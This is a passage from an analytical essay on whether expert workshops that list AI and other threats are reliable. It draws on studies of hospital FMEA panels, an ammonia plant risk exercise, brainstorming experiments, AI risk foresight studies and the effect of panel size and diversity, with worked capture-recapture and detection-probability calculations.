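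The workshops may have prevented some threats, but anyone who claims this should be able to identify who acted on their findings and how. For driverless vehicles, that might be a manufacturer that changed its security after reading the UCL report, or a plot that failed because of such a change. The evidence on fraud suggests that prevention did not happen. The National Crime Agency took part in the 2019 workshop, yet Lancaster University's researchers later found that British law enforcement lacked the tools to deal with AI-enabled crime and called for a new taskforce within the agency. Offenders were already using AI models optimised to produce child abuse imagery when Parliament received a bill to criminalise them, and neither workshop's published list had mentioned the threat.

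Organisers could make later checks much easier by recording, on the day, a few observable signs of each threat and a date by which each should appear. For impersonation, the UCL delegates might have written that by 2025 police in at least three countries would have recorded thefts of more than $1 million through live fake video. They could also have named the defences they expected to prevent such thefts, so that a later scorer could check whether anyone had tried them.

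## Would a second panel name the same threats?

Checking a threat list against events takes years, but an organiser can test its reliability within days by giving a second panel the same task and comparing the two lists. Safety researchers have done this for hospital procedures and chemical plants. In some cases the teams agreed on the main dangers, and in others their lists had little in common. Agreement varied partly because the researchers counted it differently.

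### Two groups and one pair of antibiotics

In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two multidisciplinary groups from two large English teaching hospitals in the same NHS trust (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Of the 70 staff they invited, 14 took part. Both groups analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from the aerospace and car industries in which a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail and scores every failure.

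The groups divided the process into the same five main steps. Each then named 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Together they named 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), so the overlap was 17/83, or about 20%. Dividing 17 by the 50 failures on each list instead gives 34%, and dividing it by the 100 entries on the two lists gives 17%, so a figure for agreement between panels is hard to interpret without its denominator.

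The groups also disagreed about which failures mattered most. In FMEA, a team usually scores severity, probability and detectability out of 10, then multiplies the scores to get a priority number. The two groups' numbers differed so much that a hospital with money to fix only a few failures might have fixed different ones depending on which group it asked.

Some of the instability comes from multiplying the scores. Shebl and colleagues give the example of a failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability, for a priority of 3 × 8 × 8 = 192. A failure that scores 8, 3 and 8 also gets 192. If a group raises both severity scores by one point, the priorities become 256 and 216. Two groups whose severity scores differ by one point can therefore rank the same failures differently.

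People inside one panel disagree as well. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failures separately before they met. Their scores for half of the failures differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scales. The staff then agreed on one set of scores, removed two failures and added four. A reader who sees only the agreed scores can't tell how much the staff disagreed at first.

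### Estimating what both groups missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. The same technique, called capture-recapture, can give a rough estimate of how many failures neither hospital group named. The second group found 17 of the first group's 50 failures, or 34%. If it found the same share of all failures, its own 50 are 34% of the total. In symbols, with lists of length *n*₁ and *n*₂ and *m* items in common, the total is

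*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147.

By this estimate, the two groups together found 83 of 147 failures, or about 56%, and missed about 64. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 17 matches. The Chapman method, a correction for small samples, lowers the estimated total to about 143, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 185.

The calculation assumes that the groups worked independently, so that a failure on one list was no more likely than any other to be on the second. It also assumes that all failures were equally visible, which is rarely true, because some dangers occur to nearly everyone and others to almost no one. Suppose that the process had 300 possible failures. Twenty were obvious, and each group had an 80% chance of naming each one. The other 280 were obscure, with a 12% chance each. On average, each group would name about 50 failures and the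 two lists would share about 17, as in the hospitals. The formula would still give a total of about 147, less than half of the true number, and the two lists together would cover 27% of the failures instead of 56%.

Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. Panels with similar backgrounds tend to find the same threats, and the extra matches increase *m*, which reduces *N*. The estimate can be too high if the panels have very different backgrounds. Pharmacists and software engineers, for example, may each find threats that the other group misses, leaving few matches. Most organisers recruit comparable people for a second panel, so the estimate is more likely to be too low.

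A failure that neither group had any chance of naming doesn't affect the formula. The hospital study probably contains an example. Shebl and colleagues compared the groups' lists with 22 relevant incidents staff had reported over three years. Thirteen, or 59%, were of types the groups had named. Of the other nine, two involved a prescription for the wrong route into the body, and seven involved omitted doses. Staff reported omitted doses more often than any other failure with these drugs, yet neither group had listed them.

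The 59% is close to the 56% from the formula only by coincidence, because one counts incidents and the other counts types of failure. Incident reports are also a poor record of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system detected only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. Omitted doses may be common in the database partly because they are easy to notice on a chart. Even so, a hospital that had looked at its own reports would have found the gap. The researchers recommend that FMEA teams use such records as well as their own experience.

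The severity scores also differed from the reports. The groups gave most of the matching failures a 5, 6 or 7, while staff had recorded the actual incidents as causing minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that people imagining a failure may assume its worst effects. The scores and the reports didn't correlate significantly, but this is weak evidence against the scores, because the correlation for probability was 0.77, and a correlation that high can miss significance only when there are very few pairs to compare.

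### Who decides what counts as a match?

For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours using SWIFT, a structured brainstorming technique, and named 61 risks. The other spent six hours using a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and named 72.

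Two of the researchers then compared the lists separately, and at first they agreed only moderately about which risks matched (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Some pairs were plainly the same, but others were harder to judge, such as "unaware of patient transport needs" on one list and a failure to notice patients' special requirements on the other. The researchers called these partial matches and counted each as half a match when they estimated the total number of risks at 190. The table repeats their calculation with a stricter and a looser rule, averaging the match counts from the two lists.

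| A partial match counts as | Risks in common | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 16.5 | 14% | 258 |
| Half a match (the rule Potts and colleagues used) | 22.8 | 21% | 190 |
| A full match | 29 | 28% | 150 |

The overlap in the middle row is very close to the 20% in the antibiotic study. But the choice of matching rule alone can double the overlap and cut the estimated total by more than a hundred risks. Anyone who compares two threat lists should therefore publish the rule and, ideally, the list of matches.

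Potts and colleagues changed the people, the method and the length of the workshop at the same time, so nobody can say which change caused the differences. They argue that structured methods are supposed to produce similar results whoever takes part. They also argue that if two methods are both said to find all the significant risks but their results differ substantially, at least one isn't valid. This is a fair objection to a claim of completeness, but both lists contained serious hazards and could still be useful as partial lists.

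The groups also differed on the worst risks, which is more worrying. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 hazards that it thought needed further analysis. Five of these partially matched hazards on the other group's list, seven had no match, and none matched fully. Yet nine of the ten participants believed their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Participants' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a second panel would agree.

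The two groups also missed some of the same things. Earlier incident investigations at the service had pointed to poor communication with family doctors and other services, but this problem hardly appeared on either list. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although staff took blood samples. Both groups had worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the service controlled.

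### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from chemical engineering. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant for a European project called ASSURANCE. The teams included the British safety regulator, the Dutch research institute TNO and the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams chose scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

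Unlike the hospital groups, these teams analysed risks for a living, and they shared the plant's documents, a site visit and a long list of questions and answers. The plant also limited what they could disagree about, because ammonia can escape from a tank, a pipe or a loading arm, and all of these are on the drawings. Lauridsen and colleagues add that extending the finding to accident prevention would be misleading, because the teams' methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures to prevent them.

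The teams then estimated how often each accident in a common set would happen, and the agreement largely disappeared. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was once in 2,500 years and the lowest was once in 50 million years, a factor of 20,000. Many of the reasons were mundane. The teams assumed different lengths of pipe, took failure rates from different databases, and disagreed about whether to allow for the time when the pipe was not in use.

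Six of the teams still ranked the accidents in a broadly similar order, and all six agreed that the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause an accident. It placed a break between a ship and its unloading arm among the least likely accidents, while four of the other six teams considered this the most likely. Panels may therefore agree on a ranking because they use the same ranking method, even when their underlying estimates are far apart.

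Engineers who work at different sites agree less. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), a conference paper on process safety, compared hazard reviews of two industrial processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's review as in every site's. The paper also cautions that supposedly identical plants rarely are, so some of the differences between the reviews may have reflected real differences between the plants.

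### Experts compared with a literature review

An organiser who can't afford a second panel can compare the first panel's findings with published research. In June 2019, four months after its workshop on AI crime, University College London brought 27 experts together for a day and a half to discuss cryptocurrency fraud. In *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, Trozze, Kamps and colleagues (2022) reported the results alongside a review of academic, government and company publications. The publications described 47 types of fraud. The experts produced five problem scenarios: fake wallets, investment scams, ransomware, malware that secretly mines currency on a victim's computer, and pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters inflate a coin's price and then sell.

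A coverage figure of 5/47, or 11%, would be unfair to the experts, because the organisers had asked each group to settle on a single scheme, and "investment scams" combined several of the types in the literature. Much of that literature also came after the workshop. Of the 29 types found in the academic part of the review, 17 turned up only when the researchers updated their search in November 2020, which leaves 12 at the time of the workshop.

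The two sources weren't independent either. The organisers began by presenting the review's early findings, and one of the invited talks was about pump-and-dump schemes, which then became one of the five scenarios. Agreement between the experts and the literature therefore proves little, and the differences are more informative. Many of the experts considered ransomware and fake wallets seriously harmful, although researchers had given them only modest attention. Some older academic studies had found that ransomware was not very profitable, but more recent company reports described it as growing and potentially very lucrative. The experts may therefore have been ahead of the academic research.

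The experts' five scenarios did not include phishing, although it was the third most discussed fraud in the updated academic review. Phishing was also missing from the first round of the review, which the experts had seen, so the literature and the panel may have had the same blind spot.

### Do these results apply to AI?

AI workshops differ from the hospital studies in ways that both raise and lower the expected overlap, so the hospital figure of 20% is not a reliable forecast for AI panels.

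Lists from two AI panels should overlap even less than the antibiotic groups' lists did, because AI panels usually have a much vaguer subject. The antibiotic groups agreed on the five steps of the process and still named mostly different failures. A panel that considers how AI could cause harm by 2030 has no agreed process to start from. One group may picture people confiding in chatbots, and another may picture software agents running a power grid.

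On the other hand, AI threat lists tend to have broad entries, which are easier to match. If two panels both write "cyberattacks", a scorer will probably count a match even if one panel meant ransomware and the other meant sabotage of the water supply. The ammonia teams similarly agreed on the main events and differed on the details. If AI panels follow this pattern, their threat lists will be more reproducible than their risk scenarios, because scenarios consist largely of details such as who attacks, how, and which safeguard fails.

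Shared reading and conferences should also raise the overlap between AI panels, but AI researchers don't form a single community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted the risks in AI ethics research into 60 narrow categories and those in AI safety research into 56. The ethics categories include emotional over-reliance on AI and the abuse of crowdworkers, while the safety categories include jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions) and sycophancy. The two fields share some concerns, such as malicious use. Two panels of safety researchers would probably agree more than a safety panel and an ethics panel would, so high overlap may only mean that the organisers invited the same kind of people twice.

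### Eight workshops on one chatbot

Apparently nobody has yet run independent AI risk panels on the same brief and published how much their lists overlapped. The closest example comes from *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), which used eight workshops on the risks of a companion chatbot to evaluate a brainstorming tool. The 45 AI practitioners worked in groups of four to seven for 105 minutes, without a starting list of risks. Together, the groups produced 244 distinct risks.

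*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) used a more specific brief than most. Participants received a description of an invented chatbot called Salieri and were told to imagine that they worked for the company behind it. This makes panels less likely to picture different systems, and a government workshop could do the same by choosing one product or one use of AI.

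Zhou and colleagues compared the workshops' combined risks with risks from language models, some of which played people such as parents, regulators and pharmacists. They found at least one machine-generated match for 108 of the 244 workshop risks, or 44%. This compares people with software, so it doesn't measure the workshops' reliability. A language model isn't a fully independent panel either, because it has learned from much of the same published writing that the practitioners may have read. Zhou and colleagues also criticise current risk assessment for assuming that risks are "equally visible to all evaluators", the assumption that makes the simple capture-recapture estimate too low.

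Researchers could answer much of the question from the eight original lists. They could compare every workshop with every other, which gives 28 overlaps instead of one, and see how much the overlap varies. They could also count how many risks came up in only one workshop and how many in exactly two. Suppose, with invented figures, that 150 of the 244 risks came up once and 50 came up twice. A standard formula for the minimum total, which doesn't assume that every risk is equally likely to come up, would give 244 + 150² / (2 × 50) = 469, so the eight workshops together would have found at most about half of the risks. The estimate would still leave out risks that no practitioner of this kind would think of.

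Organisers of ordinary workshops could collect similar data with almost no extra work. Most already split participants into breakout groups, and they could save each group's list before combining them. These lists would probably overlap more than those of two separate panels, because the groups have heard the same opening talk. If even these groups mostly name different threats, the organisers will know before they publish that the combined list depends heavily on who took part.

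## How much does the number of participants matter?

If a threat list depends on who took part, inviting more people should make it more complete. A short formula gives a first idea of how quickly. Suppose each participant independently has a probability *p* of noticing a certain threat. One person misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* members of a panel miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The panel therefore names the threat with probability

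1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.3, the chance that all ten members of a panel miss the threat is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the panel names it about 97% of the time. The table gives results for the usual range of workshop sizes.

| Chance that one person notices the threat | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people | 70 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 97% |
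| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 51% |

A small panel will almost certainly name the threats that many specialists would mention. It tends to miss those that only one specialist in 20 or in 100 would think of, which can be just as serious. Suppose there are thirty important threats, ten for each row of the table. Ten people would name about 15 of them, and thirty people about 20. Most of the threats the larger panel missed would come from the bottom row, where it takes 230 people to have a 90% chance of naming any given threat.

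University College London's list of AI crimes omits child abuse imagery, and the formula can also help test whether the panel was too small to think of it. If each of the 31 delegates had a 5% chance of thinking of this crime, the panel would miss it about one time in five. With a 20% chance each, the panel would miss it about one time in a thousand. The delegates included police, so the higher figure seems more realistic, and a shortage of people is not a convincing explanation. If nobody raised the crime, the delegates may have shared an assumption about which crimes the meeting was meant to cover.

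### Ten people who read the same things

The formula fails when participants share assumptions, because it treats each participant as an independent chance to notice the threat. For example, the ten members of a mixed panel might have different training and reading, and each might have an independent 30% chance of noticing a certain threat. The ten members of a uniform panel might have studied in the same department and follow the same journals, with a one-in-three chance that their shared reading covers the threat. If it does, each member has an 80% chance of noticing the threat, and if it doesn't, each has a 5% chance.

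A member of the uniform panel also notices the threat 30% of the time on average (⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 5%), so an organiser who tested people one at a time would see no difference between the panels. But the mixed panel names the threat 97% of the time and the uniform panel only 60%:

⅓ × (1 − 0.2¹⁰) + ⅔ × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.60.

Three people from the mixed panel would do better than that. Even thirty people from the uniform department would reach only 86%, about what five or six independent people would reach.

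Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, found a similar effect when people shared a source of ideas. They gave 244 students three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield, and let some of them use Google. A search for umbrella uses led to a page with ten suggestions, and students who could search listed more uses (9.7 on average, against 7.8). The researchers then pooled the lists of randomly chosen students and counted the different uses. Google users produced more different uses than the other students in pools of up to eight people, but fewer in pools of nine or more, because they kept repeating one another. Thirteen of the 68 Google users had started with the same three uses in the same order.

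Umbrellas are a very different topic from AI threats, and the students searched during the task, whereas experts mostly rely on what they have already read. Still, the experiment shows that a source can improve each person's list while making the combined list worse.

### Are five people enough?

Usability researchers have tested the discovery formula on real data because they need to know how many people should try a product to find most of its faults. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted the formula to eleven studies, five in which users tried out the software and six in which evaluators inspected it. The curves fitted well, but the average chance that one person would find a given problem ranged from 12% to 58% across the studies, with a mean of 31%. By the formula, five people would find 84% of the problems at the mean rate,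 47% at the lowest, and 99% at the highest.

Nielsen and Landauer calculated that usability tests had the highest ratio of benefits to costs with about three users or four evaluators, but they expected designers to fix the faults and test again. Their argument was narrower than the belief, common among designers, that five users are enough. For a single thorough test of a medium-large project, they put the best number at about 15. Most threat workshops happen only once, so the larger number is the better comparison. Fox (2015), in *The Science of Usability Testing*, also recommends more participants when there will be only one test, the users are diverse or the system is complex.

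Later studies exposed two problems with the rule. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random sets of five from them. The average set found 85% of the problems, as the rule would suggest, but the worst found 55% and the best 99%. An organiser with only one set of five can't tell whether it is a good or a bad one. Every set of ten found at least 80%, and every set of twenty at least 95%, so larger sets also gave more predictable results.

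The other problem is that some products have far more faults than five people can find. When the usability firm UIE tested an online music shop, the first five users found only 35% of the problems. The firm estimated that the site had more than 600 and that finding them all would take 90 tests. Faulkner's users tested a weekly time sheet. The possible harms of AI are more like the music shop's problems than the time sheet's, and there is no fixed set of pages to check for them.

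The formula also overestimates how many problems a group will find, because it uses an average detection rate. Suppose one person has a 60% chance of noticing each of half the problems and a 2% chance of noticing each of the rest. The average is 31%, so the formula predicts that five people will find 84% of the problems and fifteen people over 99%. Five would actually find 54% and fifteen 63%, because the later participants mostly rediscover the obvious problems.

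Griffin and Hauser (1991), in *The Voice of the Customer*, used a model that allows for this variation. They interviewed 30 potential customers about coolers, picnic baskets and other ways to carry food, and collected 220 different needs, 38 of which each came up in only one interview. Using their model, they estimated that ten interviews would have revealed about 70% of all needs, twenty about 84%, and the full 30 about 90%. The simple formula, with the same average chance of a person mentioning a need (16%), would have given more than 99% for 30 interviews.

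These curves probably overstate how many threats a workshop of a given size would find, because people who have carried a picnic can remember what annoyed them, while workshop participants have to imagine harms that haven't happened yet. Griffin and Hauser also found that the number of people who read the transcripts matters. They had seven analysts or teams pick out the needs, and on average each found 54% of them. The professional expert was near the bottom of the range. A workshop with thirty participants and one note-taker may therefore lose many of the ideas that participants mention.

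### Why people in one room produce fewer ideas

The formula also assumes that people say what they notice. In a project on office equipment, Griffin and Hauser compared one-hour interviews with two-hour focus groups, which typically have six to eight members. One focus group revealed 50% of the known needs and two separate interviews revealed 51%, so the several extra people in the focus group added nothing measurable.

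Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing real groups with nominal groups, in which the same number of people work separately and the researchers pool their ideas, counting duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

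Psychologists had three main explanations. People in a group have to wait their turn to speak, they may fear being judged, and they may make less effort because others will do the work. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out which mattered most.

The researchers first tested whether people make less effort in groups. Forty-eight German schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, either alone or in groups of four. Half were told that each person's output would count individually, and the rest that only the pooled total would count. If lower effort alone explained the gap between real groups and nominal groups, whose members worked alone, individual assessment should have closed it. Individual assessment raised output, but the real groups still produced 32 ideas on average, against 84 for the nominal groups.

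Fear of judgement clearly reduced the number of ideas people produced when working alone. Students who believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror offered an average of 31 ideas for improving life in the suburbs, while students without judges offered 63. But when Diehl and Stroebe introduced the same fear into both real and nominal groups, it didn't significantly reduce the difference between them. This experiment had only two groups in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

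The last experiment isolated the effect of waiting to speak. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms, where lights came on whenever another member of their group of four was speaking, and they had to stay silent until the lights went off.

| Condition | Average number of different ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear one another | 38 |
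| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106 |

Taking turns cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when the students couldn't hear anyone else and had no reason to fear the group's opinion. The ordinary groups had time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of their session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in memory and may stop developing new ones while they wait to speak. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference is very large and is consistent with most earlier experiments.

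Researchers continued to disagree about whether waiting is the main cause. A later meta-analysis of the published experiments found greater losses in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. It concluded that this pattern fits social causes, such as fear of judgement, better than waiting. Critics replied that few of the original experiments had varied these causes separately. The critics have the better argument, because an experiment that adds only waiting is stronger evidence about causes than a comparison between studies that differ in many ways. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014), which looks back on three decades of research, still identifies waiting as the major cause, though Stroebe was one of the original experimenters.

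Fear of judgement may matter more among experts than among students who hardly know each other. In a 1969 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe describe, groups produced the fewest ideas when every member believed that all the others had experience of such groups. These participants also reported feeling more inhibited, although they may have produced less because they thought the group could manage without them. Hiding people's names does not reliably help, however. *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance* (Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem, 2026) reports two field experiments, with 216 and 192 participants who worked apart, in which anonymity made no significant difference to how many ideas they produced. None of them had to speak in front of a superior, as a junior official at a government workshop might.

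### Do more ideas make a better workshop?

In the experiment with the schoolboys, the longer lists also contained more good ideas (13 compared with 3 when the boys expected individual assessment), because the average quality of the ideas was about the same in real and nominal groups. This is an advantage for a panel that wants to miss as few threats as possible.

The advantage can disappear when the panel has to choose among its ideas. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, asked groups to generate ideas and then select the best. Nominal groups produced more ideas, and more original ones, but their selections were no better. A workshop that publishes only its top five threats may therefore gain little from a longer initial list unless it also improves how it chooses.

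In *Brainstorming Groups in Context*, Sutton and Hargadon (1996) studied a product design firm and objected more broadly that laboratory researchers had judged brainstorming by its efficiency at producing ideas, without examining why organisations use it. A government might hold a workshop partly so that its security officials get to know AI researchers, which a count of ideas would not measure. Conversation can also help people combine what they know. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, a review of research on group creativity, describes how members build on each other's suggestions. This could be especially useful for risk scenarios, because the person who understands voice cloning may not know how a hospital pharmacy takes orders.

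An organiser can keep these benefits and avoid most of the waiting by having people develop ideas alone before they meet to discuss and evaluate them, as Diehl and Stroebe recommend. Suppose that taking turns halves each person's chance of contributing a certain threat, from 5% to 2.5%. A panel of ten would then name it 22% of the time instead of 40%. The organiser would need ten more experts to make up the difference, which would cost much more than half an hour of silent writing.

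## How does the choice of participants change which threats appear?

Ten more experts will identify few new threats if they think like the first ten, so an organiser has to consider who takes part as well as how many. The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), which compared the risks that experts, laypeople and language models simulating human participants named for the same four products.

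One product was a companion chatbot, of a kind many people already use. The others were a talking soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a "Death App" that would match people seeking an assisted death with providers. The toy existed as a test version, griefbots had reached small trials, and the app was only a concept.

All the participants used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which people write down what would follow from an event, then what would follow from that, and so on. For the toy, someone might write that children take their questions to it, then that parents hear less about their children's worries, then that teachers and doctors learn of serious problems later.

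The researchers recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person worked alone, so the study shows how background affects what individuals notice but not what happens when people talk. Eighteen people in each group could ask an AI system for suggestions. For the simulated panel, the researchers used six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. They assigned each copy an attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic", and ran it without access to the others' answers. They ran this panel 30 times for each product.

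| Participants | Number | Different risks per product |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, no AI help | 24 | 7 to 17 |
| Laypeople, no AI help | 24 | 14 to 20 |
| Experts who could ask for AI help | 18 | 23 to 32 |
| Laypeople who could ask for AI help | 18 | 13 to 23 |
| Simulated participants | 6 per run | 27 to 47 |

Experts with AI help listed many more risks than experts without it, while laypeople listed about as many either way. A model may have supplied some of the ideas of participants with AI help, so the simulated panel can be cleanly compared only with the 48 people who had none.

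The groups also noticed different kinds of risk. The human participants focused on direct harm to individuals and named no political or economic risks. One layperson worried, "I wouldn't know what's real". The simulated participants wrote about institutions, such as courts overloaded with lawsuits over avatars of the dead.

### How the raters judged the risks

Fröhling and colleagues were looking for "systemic" risks, which could spread widely through society. They recruited 290 more experts, including lawyers, software developers and healthcare professionals, to judge whether each risk was systemic and rate its likelihood, severity and novelty. These raters didn't know where the risks came from. A group of 170 judged 93% of the simulated participants' risks systemic, and the other 120 rated the human participants' risks. When people worked without AI help, 12% to 43% of their risks were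 judged systemic, except for the Death App, where all the risks proposed by experts were. With AI help, the paper gives the lowest share as 24% in one place and 43% in another.

This comparison favours the simulated participants. Their instructions for the last round included a definition of "systemic" adapted from guidance on the EU's AI Act, and the raters' definition also came from the Act. The definition given to the participants mentions international markets, public health and society at large. The models then wrote, for example, that a companion chatbot could lead to "pervasive disruptions in international digital commerce". Such a sentence can meet the definition without explaining how the chatbot would disrupt trade.

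In long interviews, seven specialists were stricter, calling about 75% of the simulated participants' risks systemic. One doubted that anyone could trace a collapse of social cohesion back to griefbots. Another dismissed data breaches because they are a problem with any AI product. The specialists also disagreed with one another. Of the two who assessed the Death App's risks, one called 58% systemic and the other 92%.

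The 290 experts rated the human risks as less novel than the simulated ones, but more likely and more severe. Since different experts rated the two sets, some of the difference may come from the raters.

### Why a long simulated list can mislead

Part of the simulated list's length comes from repetition. Among the 31 representative griefbot risks, mental health systems face "overwhelming demand" in one entry, face "increased demand" in another and are "overburdened" in a third. A human organiser might have merged all three. When the researchers tested their software for removing duplicates on a run with 27 risks, it removed only two.

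The simulated panel's mix of social, legal and other risks also barely changed from run to run, and few new risks appeared after about 20 runs. This mainly shows the limits of one model's output, though in a human panel it might suggest that the participants had nearly exhausted the subject. None of the risks in the final lists concerned the environment. Environmental consequences were also almost absent when the researchers tried GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3, so a larger model did not remove the gap.

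The two specialists who discussed the toy each filled that gap in a single interview by pointing out that discarded toys would add to electronic waste. One of them also asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse: "Will it ever reach the school or the police?" The seven specialists added 19 risks in total. They had the advantage of reading the simulated list first, which several said spared them from starting with a blank page.

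Fröhling and colleagues recommend using models to generate a wide range of threats and people to judge them, though they acknowledge that models tend to recombine familiar ideas. This division of work makes sense if organisers treat the models' list as candidates. But the study doesn't show that the extra candidates are real threats, because its tests rely on raters' opinions. Companion chatbots are the best product for a stronger test, since researchers could compare each group's list with harms that users have already reported. Organisers would also need to know whether a ready-made list narrows people's own thinking. Other researchers have tested this by giving groups a list of risks in advance.

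### What only one member knows

Inviting a person with unusual knowledge doesn't ensure that the panel will use that knowledge. Suppose three members of the hospital panel must decide whether to rank cloned voices used to order drugs above dosing software that nurses have stopped checking. There are four good reasons to put the cloned voices first and seven for the software, all equally persuasive.

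| Panel member | Reasons known for cloned voices | Reasons known for dosing software |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Pharmacist | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Security engineer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 6, 7 |
| All three together | 4 reasons | 7 reasons |

Each member knows four reasons for the voices and three for the software, so each arrives favouring the voices. If they shared everything they knew, they would see that the software has the stronger case. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985) used these numbers as an illustration in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, where they argued that discussion often fails to reveal the better choice.

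One cause is simple probability. If each person who knows a reason has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a reason that all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time, and a reason that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average the panel will hear

4 × 0.66 ≈ 2.6 reasons for the voices, and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 ≈ 2.5 for the software.

The software's seven-to-four lead has disappeared. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which here makes the voices more likely to win.

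Stasser and Titus asked groups of four American students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Together, the members of each group still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

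The researchers expected initial disagreement about the other two candidates to help groups do better by making members look harder at the evidence, but it made no significant difference. Seven groups with split information did choose A, and in each at least two members had favoured A from the start.

Paying participants didn't solve the problem either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best candidate, but the groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. A later meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies linked success to how much of their information the groups discussed.

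Most of this research used groups of three or four. Tausczik and Huang tested online discussions with 4 to 32 people and found that people in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings. In a workshop of thirty, misunderstandings may therefore offset some of the benefit of the added knowledge.

Hidden profiles matter more for ranking threats than for listing them. A threat gets on the list if one person mentions it and someone writes it down, but it needs several good arguments to reach the top. Still, a threat that only one or two members know about can go unmentioned, which may be why University College London's list omits child abuse imagery even though the panel included police delegates.

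### Should a panel consist of the best people?

Suppose hospitals face ten important AI threats. A panel of three security engineers each name the same six, while a nurse names three, two of which the engineers missed. Replacing one engineer with the nurse raises the panel's coverage from six threats to eight, even though the nurse names fewer threats than any engineer.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a more ambitious version of this argument. They simulated problem solvers searching for high points on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height. A solver has three step lengths, such as 4, 5 and 12. It tries each in turn, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when none of its steps reaches a higher point. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search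 ends when no solver can get higher.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine and step lengths of up to 12. Randomly chosen solvers averaged a height of 94.8 out of 100, and the nine best individual solvers averaged 92.5. The random group did better on 97.6% of the rings. The best solvers tended to have the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

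Hong and Page also offered a theorem with four main premises: a solver never makes a solution worse; no solver always finds the best solution; whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one solver can improve it; and one solver is better on average than all the others. From these premises they concluded that, with a large enough pool, a random group will beat a group of the best individuals.

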